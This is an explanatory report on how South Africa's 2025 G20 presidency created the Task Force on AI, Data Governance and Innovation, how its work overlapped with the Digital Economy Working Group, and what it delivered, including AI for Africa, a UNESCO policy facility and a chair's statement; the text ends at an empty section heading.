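# The G20 Task Force on AI, Data Governance and Innovation: Founding and Mandate under South Africa's 2025 Presidency

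## What is a G20 task force, and how did South Africa create one for AI?

The G20 Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (AI), Data Governance and Innovation was a temporary body of government officials. South Africa created it for its G20 presidency, which ran from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, along with two other task forces, one on economic growth and one on food security. Before then, most G20 discussion of AI had taken place in a standing group of officials, the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG).

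### The G20 and its presidency

The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of state and government have also met since 2008, when the global financial crisis required decisions at a higher level. By the G20's own figures, its members account for about 85% of world output, over 75% of world trade and two-thirds of the world's population. Its agenda was almost entirely macroeconomic at first, but now also includes health, agriculture, climate change and the digital economy.

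Despite its economic weight, the G20 has no charter, founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its commitments are not legally binding. In the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which reviews the forum's first full cycle of presidencies, 80% of members called the present level of informality appropriate. Some argued that members can reach agreement because nothing they agree is binding. But this informality also weakens follow-through, and 35% of members thought the G20 had not been effective in carrying out its earlier commitments. Decisions require consensus. If the ministers of all members agree on a text, they issue it as a ministerial declaration. Otherwise, the country in the chair can publish a chair's statement in its own name.

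The G20 has no secretariat, so the country that holds its one-year presidency sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and organises the staff work. The 19 member countries form five groups of at most four, and each year the presidency passes to a country from a different group. South Africa, which shares a group with India, Russia and Türkiye, was the first African country to hold it. The previous, current and next presidencies form a "troika" meant to provide continuity. In 2025 these were Brazil, South Africa and the United States. Fewer than half of the members told the reviewers that the troika had been effective in following up past commitments, so a project that one presidency starts may not continue under the next.

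The G20 divides its work into two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run the finance track, which covers fiscal and monetary policy, financial regulation and international taxation. The sherpa track covers most other subjects, from trade and employment to the digital economy. A sherpa, named after the Himalayan people who guide climbers to the summit, is a leader's personal representative and negotiates for the leader during the year. South Africa's sherpa was Zane Dangor, the most senior official in its foreign ministry. Officials do most of the detailed work in groups that each cover a single subject. The presidency prepares "issues notes" on which these groups base their agendas, according to Global Issues' explanatory article *The G20* (2025). A group's year often ends with a meeting of ministers, and the results then go to the leaders' summit.

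### Working groups and task forces

A working group is a standing body that carries over from one presidency to the next. By November 2025 there were 21, with 15 in the sherpa track and six in the finance track. The host country can set up task forces each year on the issues it considers most pressing, according to *What is the G20* (2025) by the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a South African think tank. Their subjects usually span several working groups, often in both tracks, and most task forces end with the presidency that created them.

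The distinction is loose in practice, because a founding presidency may intend a task force to be temporary but later presidencies can decide otherwise. The DEWG began as a task force, which China convened in 2016, and became a working group under Italy's presidency in 2021. The Joint Finance-Health Task Force, created in 2021 in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, has met every year since without becoming a working group.

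South Africa took its model from Brazil, which held the G20 presidency in 2024. *Brasil's G20 Presidency* (2024) listed three task forces, all tied to both the sherpa and finance tracks. The finance-health task force already existed, and the other two were new. One covered hunger and poverty. The other covered mobilisation against climate change, and its work led to a ministerial declaration in Washington in October 2024.

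The hunger task force is the best example of what a task force can do in one year. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced it at the New Delhi summit in 2023, before Brazil's term began, and its only aim was to set up a Global Alliance Against Hunger and Poverty that any country could join. Brazil's G20 presidency describes the process in *Task Force for a Global Alliance Against Hunger and Poverty* (2024). Officials spent the first half of the year discussing the alliance's design with members and other partners. On 24 July 2024 ministers approved its four founding documents, including its terms of reference and a template for the pledge each participant would sign. Countries and organisations could then join ahead of the launch at the November summit. The task force could close after the launch because a support mechanism outside the G20 was to manage the alliance, with offices planned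 in Rome, Addis Ababa, Bangkok, Brasília and Washington.

G20 members have mixed views of task forces. The South African Presidency surveyed them in May and June 2025, while its own three task forces were at work. Of the members that replied, 30% rated time-bound task forces effective, 30% rated them ineffective and 40% were neutral. Several wanted task forces only in exceptional circumstances. Some thought each one should sit under the most relevant working group, so that the right ministers would back its results and it would not duplicate other work.

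The task force on AI, data governance and innovation was an intergovernmental body. It can be confused with the task forces run by engagement groups around the official G20. In these dozen or so groups, non-governmental participants from member countries draw up recommendations for the leaders. The groups can lobby the G20, but they do not negotiate for any government. The T20 brings together think tanks, and T20 South Africa's *Task Forces* lists five for 2025, including one on digital transformation. The B20, which brings together businesses, also had a digital transformation task force. Its co-chairs included executives from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Vodacom Group, according to B20 South Africa's *Digital Transformation Task Force*.

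### From a line in a speech to a task force

South Africa officially presented its three task forces in December 2024, but a government document had mentioned one on AI in late October, and AI had been among the plans for the presidency since September. On 25 September 2024, at a G20 meeting at the United Nations, Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola (2024), in *G20 Troika High Level*, set out his country's plans for the coming year. He put "Cross Cutting Initiatives on Artificial Intelligence" last in a list of further issues, after food security and the blue economy, and did not mention a task force.

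A month later, the South African Government's *Key messages G20 South Africa Presidency* (2024), a set of talking points dated 25 October, listed a task force on AI among several that the government had already "established". That description was premature, since ministers were still calling the AI body a proposal weeks afterwards, and another task force on the list, on critical minerals, never became one of the three. The document does show that the government had settled on the format, at least in outline, before its presidency began.

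South Africa gave AI more prominence in November. Dangor told the Brazilian newspaper Valor that AI and innovation for developing countries would be among the priorities (Zarur and Martini, 2024). When Brazil handed over the presidency in Rio de Janeiro on 19 November, President Cyril Ramaphosa named "Artificial Intelligence and Innovation for Sustainable Development" as the third of three high-level priorities, again without mentioning a task force (*Remarks by President Cyril Ramaphosa at the G20 Closing and Handover Ceremony*). Nine days later, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in Ramaphosa's office, told a conference in Cape Town that South Africa was proposing a task force on AI to bring Africa's priorities and regional perspectives into international discussions of AI governance, according to the government news agency SAnews (*SA to advocate for transformative policies during G20 presidency*,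 2024).

South Africa's term began on 1 December. Two days later, at the official launch in Cape Town, Ramaphosa announced "three dedicated task forces" for cross-cutting issues (*Remarks by President Cyril Ramaphosa at the launch of South Africa's G20*, 2024). The first was on Inclusive Economic Growth, Industrialisation, Employment and Reduced Inequality, the second on Food Security, and the third on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. None of the statements from September to November had included "data governance" in the task force's title.

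The South African G20 Presidency's founding document, the undated *G20 South Africa Presidency Concept Note and Calendar*, gives each task force a chapter. The growth task force was to draft G20 principles on inclusive growth, jobs and equality. The food task force was to look at the causes of high and unstable food prices, regionally and worldwide. The plans for the AI task force included an "AI for Africa" initiative and a facility to help governments write technology policy. The text uses the AI task force's longer title, but the calendar at the back still has the older one, without data governance, which suggests that the organisers added the subject late.

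All three task forces were to bring together people from the sherpa and finance tracks, and the calendar marks their meetings as joint. When the sherpas first met, in Johannesburg on 9 and 10 December, Lamola also presented the "temporary Task Forces" as part of an effort to bring the two tracks closer together, according to Khumalo's *G20 presidency to tackle global challenges*. Khumalo also mentions task forces on debt, energy transitions and critical minerals, but in the concept note these are themes for the whole presidency and have no task forces of their own.

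None of these texts contains a formal decision by the members to found the task force. South Africa announced it, described it and added it to the G20 calendar, and political backing followed. Paton's *SA wins endorsement for G20 agenda* reports that members strongly supported the proposed priorities, including AI governance, at that first sherpa meeting, but that it was uncertain how much of the American support would survive Donald Trump's return to office. In February 2025 the G20's foreign ministers endorsed the presidency's priorities and key deliverables, according to the South African cabinet, as reported in SAnews' *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting reflected on geopolitical challenges, says Cabinet* (2025).

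### No permanent structures

In the launch speech, Ramaphosa also promised that South Africa "will not create any new working groups or permanent structures". His reason was that the G20 should stay focused on global economic and financial problems and should not replace the United Nations or other existing institutions.

The promise addressed a widespread complaint, as 80% of members in the 2025 survey were unhappy with the number of working groups in the sherpa track. South Africa was also running the review of the G20's first cycle and asking whether the forum had grown too large, so another standing group would have been hard to justify.

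The pledge ruled out a permanent G20 body for AI but allowed a task force, because a task force would end. According to the G20's *South Africa’s Presidency*, a page on the presidency's website, the task forces were meant to conclude in November 2025, and the next chair would decide whether to continue them. The AI task force therefore had a little under twelve months, after which the United States, which held the next presidency, could let it lapse without having to abolish it. To economise, the organisers planned to hold its in-person meetings back-to-back with those of existing working groups.

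Brazil's hunger task force had faced a similar deadline and set up the Global Alliance to continue its work. South Africa's pledge did not rule out doing the same, since the Global Alliance is not a G20 working group. But it meant that any work the AI task force wanted to continue would need another body to host it or a later presidency willing to take it up.

### "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability"

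Every G20 presidency has a theme. In September 2024 Lamola gave South Africa's as "Solidarity, Equality and Sustainable Development", but by late October "Sustainable Development" had become "Sustainability". In the launch speech Ramaphosa tied solidarity to the people most at risk of being left behind, equality to fair treatment and equal opportunities for individuals and nations, and sustainability to providing for the present without harming future generations. The concept note links the theme to Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interdependence often translated as "I am because we are".

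In *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development*, Mondli Gungubele, South Africa's deputy minister of communications and digital technologies, explained what solidarity, equality and sustainability mean for AI. He was opening the task force's second meeting, in Gqeberha in April 2025. Solidarity, in his reading, meant that everyone involved in developing AI shares responsibility for governing it ethically, that countries and sectors cooperate, and that benefits and risks are spread fairly, especially for underserved and vulnerable communities. Equality meant that AI and data practices should be fair and useful to people whatever their race, gender, nationality or income. Sustainability meant developing and governing AI to benefit present and future generations while limiting harm to society and the environment.

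These definitions are loose. The first two overlap heavily, since both concern who gains from AI and who is harmed by it, and an official could not use any of the three to choose a policy. Gungubele's priorities are clearer in the concrete parts of the speech, which dealt mostly with access. He spoke of affordable internet for everyone and of a state programme that had connected over a million South African households. He also announced that 3,000 graphics processors, the chips on which developers train and run AI models, would reach the country by June through a partnership with the businessman Strive Masiyiwa and the chipmaker NVIDIA. He raised bias, surveillance and misinformation as risks, but the question he put to the delegates was whether AI would deepen the divisions between countries or help to close them.

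## Why did AI get a task force when a working group already covered it?

South Africa argued mainly that AI now affected many G20 working groups as well as the finance track, and that developing countries needed a platform to discuss it. The DEWG nevertheless kept its own AI programme in 2025. The two bodies' work overlapped heavily, and there is little public evidence that the task force coordinated other working groups' work on AI.

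### The G20's record on AI from 2019 to 2024

The G20 first agreed on a text about AI in June 2019, under Japan's presidency, when trade and digital ministers meeting in Tsukuba adopted the G20 AI Principles. The principles came from a recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted with six other countries a month earlier. They call on developers and users of AI to be fair and accountable, to make decisions transparently, and to respect the rule of law, privacy, equality and labour rights. G20 leaders welcomed the principles at that year's summit and described them as "non-binding", according to *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of G20 texts and news from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation.

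Over the next few years the leaders mostly referred back to the principles. In 2020 they took note of examples of national policies that applied them. In 2021 they promised to advance the principles with the needs of small firms and start-ups in mind, and welcomed a set of policy examples on that subject. The passage on digital policy that CAIDP reproduces from the 2022 declaration does not mention AI. In 2023, under India's presidency, the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration returned to the subject in a provision called "Harnessing AI Responsibly for Good and All".

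Brazil gave the DEWG a larger role in 2024. One of the group's themes that year was AI for sustainable development and reducing inequality, and a side event covered the uneven global distribution of AI infrastructure. In September, the digital ministers adopted a declaration in Maceió. Its annex, prepared with support from UNESCO, covered the resources countries need to develop and use AI. Four engagement groups, representing think tanks, women, labour and civil society, jointly issued the São Luís Declaration on AI.

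South Africa therefore inherited voluntary principles, collections of policy examples, an annex on resources, and a working group that had just spent a year on AI and inequality.

### The presidency's reasons

In its concept note, the South African G20 Presidency based its case for a task force on the nature of AI and the needs of developing countries. It did not say what was wrong with leaving AI to the DEWG.

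AI comes up in many parts of the G20. Besides the digital economy, the concept note lists employment, the environment, education, culture, research, information integrity, trade, agriculture and the finance track. The DEWG reports to digital ministers, so it could not easily follow what labour or finance officials were doing about AI. The task force was meant to span both the Sherpa and finance tracks.

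The presidency also wanted to treat AI and data governance as one subject, because developers train AI systems on data. At the task force's second meeting, in April 2025, Gungubele called data "the bedrock upon which AI is built". The presidency thought the G20 needed to agree on principles such as data diversity and quality and the protection of personal information. It objected to an "individualistic, exploitative model of data ownership" and favoured community control and a fairer distribution of the value that data creates.

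Much of the concept note's chapter on AI describes the barriers developing countries face, including poor access to digital infrastructure, a shortage of skilled people, weak research institutions, gaps in regulation and the concentration of the AI market in a few firms. The presidency warned that poorer countries could become sources of data and cheap digital labour while importing the finished products. It wanted the task force to rally support for the African Union's AI strategy. South Africa (2025) gave a similar explanation in a June paper for the council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. It said that Africa and other developing countries risked falling further behind without investment and greater capacity, and that they also needed this capacity to protect people from the dangers of AI.

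Finally, the presidency thought it "imperative" for the G20 to contribute to a debate already under way at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI, one on safe, secure and trustworthy systems and the other on international cooperation to help countries build their capacity. In September that year UN members had agreed to the Global Digital Compact, which calls for fairness, accountability and human oversight in AI governance. The presidency saw policy moving from principles to implementation. In April 2025 Gungubele added that the task force was an opportunity to respond to the "fragmented approach" in international AI governance.

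Of these reasons, only the spread of AI across working groups and tracks calls for a body outside the DEWG. The DEWG could have handled the others, and already did to some extent. Brazil had used it to discuss inequality between countries. The group's 2025 programme, set out in G20 South Africa's *Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)*, placed data governance "at the core of managing AI systems" and cited the Global Digital Compact as a basis for its work. The case for a separate task force therefore depends largely on whether it could coordinate other groups.

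### A "nerve centre" for AI

The concept note gave the task force a modest coordinating role. It was to consider the working groups' conclusions about AI and data and incorporate the relevant ones into a high-level statement at the end of the year.

By June officials were describing a more ambitious role for the task force. Opening its third meeting, in Limpopo, Gungubele said it was "no longer simply a platform for ideas" but had become "the nerve centre for monitoring and shaping how AI is addressed" across every G20 working group, so that no AI matter in tourism, health, education or climate policy would "fall through the cracks" (*3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*).

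He gave the task force the job of mapping the areas where AI had a significant effect and identifying where policy was needed. It was also to make the language and positions on AI consistent across all G20 texts, and to bring AI experts together with professionals from other fields. Its duty was "to coordinate, track, and advise", without centralising control.

That last condition meant the task force had to rely on persuasion. Neither the speech nor the concept note gave it the power to change another group's text or required other groups to report to it. According to CAIDP, delegates had discussed the task force's terms of reference in April and broadly welcomed its scope and objectives.

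### The DEWG's own AI programme

AI remained part of the DEWG's work after the task force was created. "Equitable, inclusive and just artificial intelligence" was the last of the four priorities in the working group's 2025 programme, though the G20 page on the group listed AI first. The programme set out five deliverables on AI. The table compares them with the task force's original plans in the concept note.

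| Subject | DEWG | Task force |
|---|---|---|
| National AI policy | Key elements of strategies, policies and regulation, drawn from international experience | A facility to help governments write strategies, policies and laws |
| Data | Guidelines on access to data for small firms and researchers | A dialogue on data governance |
| Inequality and development | A workshop on AI and inequality, and a toolkit to reduce it | The "AI for Africa" initiative, and a workshop on ethical uses of AI for development |
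| Deepfakes | A workshop on generative AI and information integrity | Nothing specific |
| AI in other working groups | Nothing specific | A high-level statement drawing on their results |

The two bodies overlapped most clearly on national policy, where both set out to help governments decide how to respond to AI. The DEWG planned to collect experience from around the world, and the task force planned to create a lasting source of advice. On data, the DEWG had the narrower aim of helping small firms and researchers obtain it, while the task force took up the general principles.

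The organisers also seem to have divided some of the work as they went along. The G20 page, which reads like an earlier plan, lists a DEWG item on using AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, with the ITU as a source of examples. That item is missing from the DEWG's later list, but the task force planned a workshop on the same subject with the ITU.

Even people close to the process did not always distinguish between the two bodies. Solly Malatsi, South Africa's minister of communications and digital technologies, opened both with a single speech in Gqeberha in April. In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*, he presented ethical AI as one of the four pillars of the whole digital agenda and left the sharing of regulatory practice to the "Task Force discussions". SAnews, the government's news agency, merged the names in *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20*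 (2025), which described Malatsi as addressing the "Digital Economy Working Group Task Force on AI".

### One workshop in two statements

The deepfakes workshop is an example of DEWG work that ended up in the task force's results. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Generative AI was making them better and cheaper, so the DEWG planned the workshop to consider their effect on information integrity, meaning the reliability of the information people receive. The workshop continued a theme from Brazil's presidency.

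The preparation also took place within the DEWG. Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, and the Brazilian research centre CETIC supported an issue brief for the group's fourth priority. The brief recommended scenario planning, human rights risk assessments, and common technical standards for tracing where content comes from, according to Research ICT Africa's *Plumbing the depths of deepfakes*. In its paper for the ITU, South Africa described the planned workshop as part of the DEWG's work, reported that G20 members supported the workshop, and dealt with the task force separately.

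The digital ministers' meeting ended on 29 September with the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Chair's Statement* (2025). One paragraph records that "the G20 members participated in the workshop" and considered improving the detection of false information and labelling AI-generated content. It adds that users need digital skills and the media can help alert the public.

The G20 AI Task Force's *Chair's Statement* (2025) followed a day later. It refers to the DEWG's discussions and then lists "additional key themes". One of these is information integrity, which it covers in nearly the same paragraph as the DEWG's statement. The one notable change is the wording that "some G20 members" attended the workshop. The task force's statement also names the DEWG's statement as its first annex, so the paragraph appears twice in the complete document.

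The repetition gave the subject more prominence but no new content. Campaigners from the M20, an initiative of media organisations, had complained during the year that South Africa was neglecting information integrity. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa needs a voice on information integrity and media freedom* describes the issue as "somewhat relegated" compared with 2024. The M20 later welcomed both statements. According to the Mail & Guardian, it credited the DEWG's statement with recognising the media's role in warning about deepfakes, although the task force's statement has the same wording.

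The two statements also share a sentence committing the meeting to "risk-based and human-centric" AI policy. Both welcome the two UN resolutions, refer to the 2019 principles, and recommend pools of shared data and fair access for smaller firms.

The task force's statement adds sections on AI in scientific research and the public sector, and an annex on data governance that encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI development where they "extract data value". It also covers AI for Africa and the policy facility, the two projects most clearly its own. The DEWG's statement goes further on the harms of generative AI, including fraud and sexual images made without consent.

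### Did the task force coordinate other working groups?

In Limpopo, Gungubele gave one example of AI work in another group, a tourism hackathon where young people would design digital tools for the industry. He said his department, the DCDT, had supported it together with the Western Cape government and a national media training institute.

The hackathon is weak evidence of coordination by the task force. On 5 March, the tourism working group agreed on AI for start-ups and small firms as its first priority, according to the South African Government's *Tourism on second G20 Tourism Working Group meeting*. Tourism minister Patricia de Lille announced the hackathon in Johannesburg on 5 May, before the task force met in Limpopo, as Tourism Update's *Tourism hackathon drives youth skills and innovation* reported. Published accounts of the task force's first two meetings do not mention tourism.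 Gungubele credited the tourism group with the proposal and the DCDT with the support, so the hackathon shows two South African ministries cooperating on a project that one of them started.

The final statement names only one working group, the DEWG, although the concept note had promised to draw on results from employment, education, agriculture and other fields. It does not map AI across the G20's sectors or mention the finance track. In April, Gungubele had named the South African departments responsible for communications, science and foreign affairs as partners in the work, but not the National Treasury, which would have been the natural link to the finance track.

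The DCDT led both bodies and could have kept their texts aligned without a task force, even if the matching sentences in the two statements count as a small success for consistent language. The published record does not show the "nerve centre" coordinating with other groups, though officials may have done so without leaving a public record.

### Stated reasons and inferred motives

Prominence was another reason for the task force, and Malatsi came close to saying so when he opened its ministerial meeting on 30 September. He said its establishment reflected the priority that South Africa "and indeed most countries across the G20" gave to AI, data governance and innovation, according to the Department of Communications & Digital Technologies' *Minister Malatsi Opens G20 AI Task Force* (2025). The task force gave AI its own ministerial meeting and statement, instead of one section in the DEWG's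 statement, whether or not it coordinated anyone's work.

Partners and observers have suggested wider purposes. In *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure*, Opp and Massally (2025) called the task force a "coalition-building platform" for closing the gap in access to AI. Both work for the UN Development Programme, which supported the presidency. They described digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, as central to the DEWG. The DEWG also had its own AI programme, so the two groups' work was not divided as neatly as this description suggests.

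The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the ministers that the task force had addressed priorities "championed by developing country G20 members". It added that the work echoed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes South Africa. Gungubele praised a recent declaration by BRICS communications ministers in his Limpopo speech, but the resemblance between the task force's work and the BRICS leaders' statement does not show that South Africa created the task force to advance a BRICS agenda.

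Research ICT Africa, which worked with both bodies, argued in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) that rivalry between the great powers over key points in the technology supply chain made the task force especially relevant. It also credited South Africa with widening a "narrow" G20 focus on privacy and security to include mining, data labelling and the energy use of data centres, though Brazil's work on inequality the year before suggests the focus was already broader. The presidency did not give rivalry between states as a reason in the concept note's chapter on AI, which mentions only market concentration. In April, Gungubele had named both the United States and China among the countries whose progress in AI South Africa should learn from.

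## What was the task force asked to do, and what did it deliver?

South Africa promised four things from the task force: an "AI for Africa" initiative, a facility to help governments write technology policy, two workshops, and a high-level statement. All four existed in some form after ministers met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025. But the initiative relied on voluntary contributions, and the statement contained few firm commitments. A report on best practices, due after one of the workshops, is missing from the presidency's list of results.

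### The mandate

The fullest public account of the mandate is section 2.3 of the presidency's concept note, about three pages long. Delegates discussed terms of reference in April, but the presidency does not appear to have published them. A later concept note for the task force alone does not appear to be public either, but Harmse summarised it in *G20 Task Force Three* for the South African magazine Farmer's Weekly.

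The South African G20 Presidency made connectivity, gender equality and cultural diversity central themes for the task force (section 2.3). The rest of the mandate consists mostly of products for the task force to complete within the year.

The presidency also warned that without strict ethical guidelines, security measures and oversight, AI could breach people's privacy, reproduce bias, spread misinformation and hate speech, contribute to racial and gender violence, and worsen social inequality. It listed AI's possible effect on employment, along with market concentration, among the obstacles facing developing countries. The later note also covered labour exploitation and environmental damage, according to Harmse.

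The presidency's list does not include loss of human control over advanced AI. The final statement comes closest when it mentions "agentic AI" (systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision), but only as a challenge for data governance.

### The AI for Africa initiative

AI for Africa was meant to speed up the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union (AU) had adopted in 2024. The concept note listed gaps for the initiative to fill in skills, employment, computing infrastructure, ethical policy and institutional capacity. The initiative was to rely on "voluntary and in-kind commitments" from G20 members and companies, with backing from UNESCO, the ITU, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank.

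By June the plan included a conference. Gungubele told the task force's third meeting that the conference would present AI projects from all 54 African countries and connect them with investors and partners abroad. It took place in Cape Town on 30 September and 1 October, with support from UNESCO, and the initiative was launched there (Research ICT Africa, *RIA hosts United Nations Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, 2025).

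The AU hoped for much more from the initiative than access to other people's technology. In her *Keynote Statement* at the conference, Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the AU Commission (the union's executive body), called for African computing power, digital identity systems that work across borders, and intellectual property owned by Africans. She said that sovereignty "does not mean isolation" but entering partnerships "from a position of strength". She mentioned a funding gap without giving a figure, and ended by appealing for support for the initiative.

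The ministers' meeting that day acknowledged "a voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the AU. In the chair's statement, the G20 AI Task Force credited the AU with developing it in collaboration with the presidency. The AU might therefore continue the initiative after South Africa's term, since it already had a strategy to carry out. The statement makes one fairly direct promise, "We will promote access to computing power in African countries", which also covers training, representative datasets and infrastructure. It does not name an office to run the initiative, set targets or dates, or commit any sum of money, and only encourages voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources. In November, the G20 leaders welcomed the launch on similar terms, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation.

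*AI for Africa Conference 2025*, an account from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), puts Africa's share of the global AI market at 2.5% and of projected worldwide AI investment at 0.3%. It also gives a forecast that AI could add up to $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. The African Development Bank's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025) gives a much lower figure of $1 trillion by 2035. The bank developed its report under the G20's digital working group, not the task force.

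### Who paid for AI in Africa?

Britain made the clearest financial response. On 1 October 2025, the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* presented two projects as a response to AI for Africa. One was the £2.75 million AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, to which the British foreign ministry contributed £1 million. Its partners were Canada's International Development Research Centre and Community Jameel, a philanthropic funder. The alliance was part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

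The alliance pays for experiments that test which AI tools benefit people in Africa and Asia. The results could stop governments from spending money on tools that do not work, but the alliance does not supply the computing power or datasets that AI for Africa was to provide.

The other British-backed project was an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town. Its researchers were to develop ways to detect AI-related harms, including tools in several African languages, and to train students and policymakers. The hub was the twelfth laboratory supported through an existing British and Canadian programme, so AI for Africa did not need a new funding channel. The announcement gave no separate budget for the hub.

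Germany's development ministry (BMZ) welcomed the results of the conference and expressed "strong interest" in the formal commitments made by G20 members, but it did not say what those commitments were or give a figure for German support. Its representative also discussed cooperation with South African officials on digital sovereignty, AI in public administration and AI in local languages. The two countries already had joint programmes.

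A dedicated fund was only an idea when the initiative started. At the conference, the South Centre (2025) offered legal and policy help as governments explored "new financing mechanisms such as the AI for Africa Fund". It also recommended common standards and coordinated policymaking to keep national strategies, AU frameworks and trade rules from conflicting.

Much larger sums followed, but from separate projects. At the Johannesburg summit in November, the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion plan for AI infrastructure and public services in Africa (Africa Briefing, *UAE launches $1bn plan for Africa's AI*). In February 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi. They want to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 and help create up to 40 million jobs, according to Fintech News. Whitehead (2026) reported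 in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* that the two organisations were moving the programme into delivery in October 2026.

Both organisations had supplied expertise to the task force, so some of its discussions may have influenced their plans. But they designed the programme with private partners, and $10 billion is a fundraising target, not money already committed to AI for Africa.

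The AU also signed a memorandum of understanding with Google on 17 February 2026, based partly on the Continental AI Strategy, according to CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity*. AI for Africa was created to advance the same strategy, but that does not make the agreement a result of the G20 initiative.

Investment in African AI was clearly growing, but only the British announcement explicitly presented new money as a response to AI for Africa, and one of its two projects extended an existing programme. Before the handover to the United States, Research ICT Africa had asked how countries of the Global South could sustain their partnerships and build shared digital resources.

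### The Technology Policy Assistance Facility

The second deliverable was the Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF). It was meant for developing countries as well as G20 members. A ministry with few specialists could use it to draw on experience elsewhere. In June, Gungubele described the facility as a "knowledge-sharing and support mechanism" that would help governments keep up with AI policy, ethics and regulation.

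UNESCO took on the task, and the facility took the form of an online platform. At the September meeting, ministers welcomed its "establishment", which was a stronger endorsement than "acknowledged", the word they used for AI for Africa. They said the facility "can support" governments in shaping AI policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest. No government has to use it or follow its advice.

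Because UNESCO hosts the TPAF, the facility could outlast the task force without the next presidency's support, much like Brazil's hunger alliance. It is therefore the deliverable most likely to last, but there is little evidence yet of what it has achieved. The published accounts of the task force do not give its budget or name a government that has changed a law or policy with its help.

### Workshops and toolkits

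The concept note included plans for two high-level workshops. The Data Governance Dialogue was meant to find common ground between the engagement groups and officials from the sherpa and finance tracks. The other was meant to demonstrate ethical uses of AI for sustainable development and produce a report on best practices. The ITU, UNESCO, the UNDP and South African AI hubs were to take part in it.

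The data workshop left the clearest record. The AU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and Research ICT Africa produced "Data Governance Priorities for Equitable and Sustainable AI" to help countries develop their own approaches. UNESCO added a toolkit that relates data systems to the G20's themes. It covers synthetic data, which is generated by computers rather than collected from the world, and the roles of data protection authorities and access-to-information regulators.

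Ministers "noted" these products, which is weaker than adopting them. The published annex briefly summarizes the workshop and its documents but does not include the full text of the priorities. It also does not record whether finance officials took part, although one aim of the workshop was to bring the two tracks together.

According to Harmse, the workshop on ethical uses took place and showcased "rights-promoting" applications. The chair's statement does not mention the workshop or the promised report. It does mention a UNESCO issue brief, but that brief is about training public servants for digital change.

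The task force later added a workshop on the scientific divide, the gap between countries in their ability to do research. Harmse reports that the workshop explored how AI could support research and innovation across Africa. The final statement does not mention the workshop but has a section on the same subject. Ministers encouraged cooperation on computing infrastructure, datasets, training and joint research programmes. They also said that open-source software and shared data could help local AI developers, provided the owners shared them on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms".

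### The chair's statement

The last deliverable in the concept note was to commit the G20 to developing and spreading ethical, accessible, resource-efficient and environmentally friendly AI. The note called it both a "high-level statement" and a "declaration", but the result was a chair's statement.

Apart from the data annex, the statement mostly sets out principles and encourages cooperation. It affirms that "jurisdictions are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI" in line with international law and their own legal frameworks. This allows a developing country to write stricter rules than its trading partners, but it also allows any government to write few rules.

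Ministers supported the use of AI in public services, as long as governments respect human rights and remain transparent and accountable. They also said civil servants need digital skills as well as knowledge of their own fields. This advice would be useful to a ministry about to buy an AI system, but the statement sets no common standard for testing them or for deciding which uses to forbid.

In April, Malatsi urged G20 members on South Africa's behalf to support AI for languages with little digital material, and to share data and tools. He pointed out that the world has over 7,000 languages but developers train most models on only a tiny fraction of them, SAnews reported. In September, ministers agreed that good datasets in indigenous and local languages were "essential". They added that access should respect traditional knowledge, local ownership and copyright, and allow for fair remuneration.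 These conditions protect the communities that supply the material, but the ministers did not commit to sharing any data or tools themselves.

The statement almost entirely omits the environmental promise. It uses the word "sustainable" several times, but outside the attached working-group statement it does not mention the energy or water that AI consumes, or commit anyone to resource-efficient technology. It also does not discuss AI's effect on jobs, although the concept note had listed employment as a concern.

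### From data ownership to "data free flow with trust"

The language on data changed considerably between the concept note and the final statement. The presidency had begun by criticizing an "exploitative model of data ownership" and calling for community control.

In September the data annex recorded that the task force's discussions had "referenced the importance of data free flow with trust". Japan promoted this idea during its 2019 G20 presidency. Its supporters want data to cross borders freely, as long as privacy, security and intellectual property are adequately protected. The annex links the idea to compatible technical standards, access to datasets and innovation.

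The two positions are partly compatible, since a community could control recordings of its language and still license them to a foreign company. But community control includes the power to refuse, whereas the case for free flow starts from the benefits of letting data move.

Parts of South Africa's original argument survived, including the idea that technology companies "extract data value". The annex connects data governance with "consent and compensation for rights holders" and supports local data pools funded partly through public-private partnerships. However, the explicit criticism of exploitation and the general call for community control are gone. Compensation for rights holders is also narrower than a fair distribution of data's value, because people whose speech or behaviour helps train a model may have no legal right to payment.

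The published record has no drafts showing who asked for the changes. The final wording fits better with the policies of members that favour open data flows, so compromise is a likely explanation. The AU's public position stayed closer to the concept note. On the day of the ministers' meeting, Haddadi called for "safeguarding our data as a strategic asset".

### The South Centre's assessment

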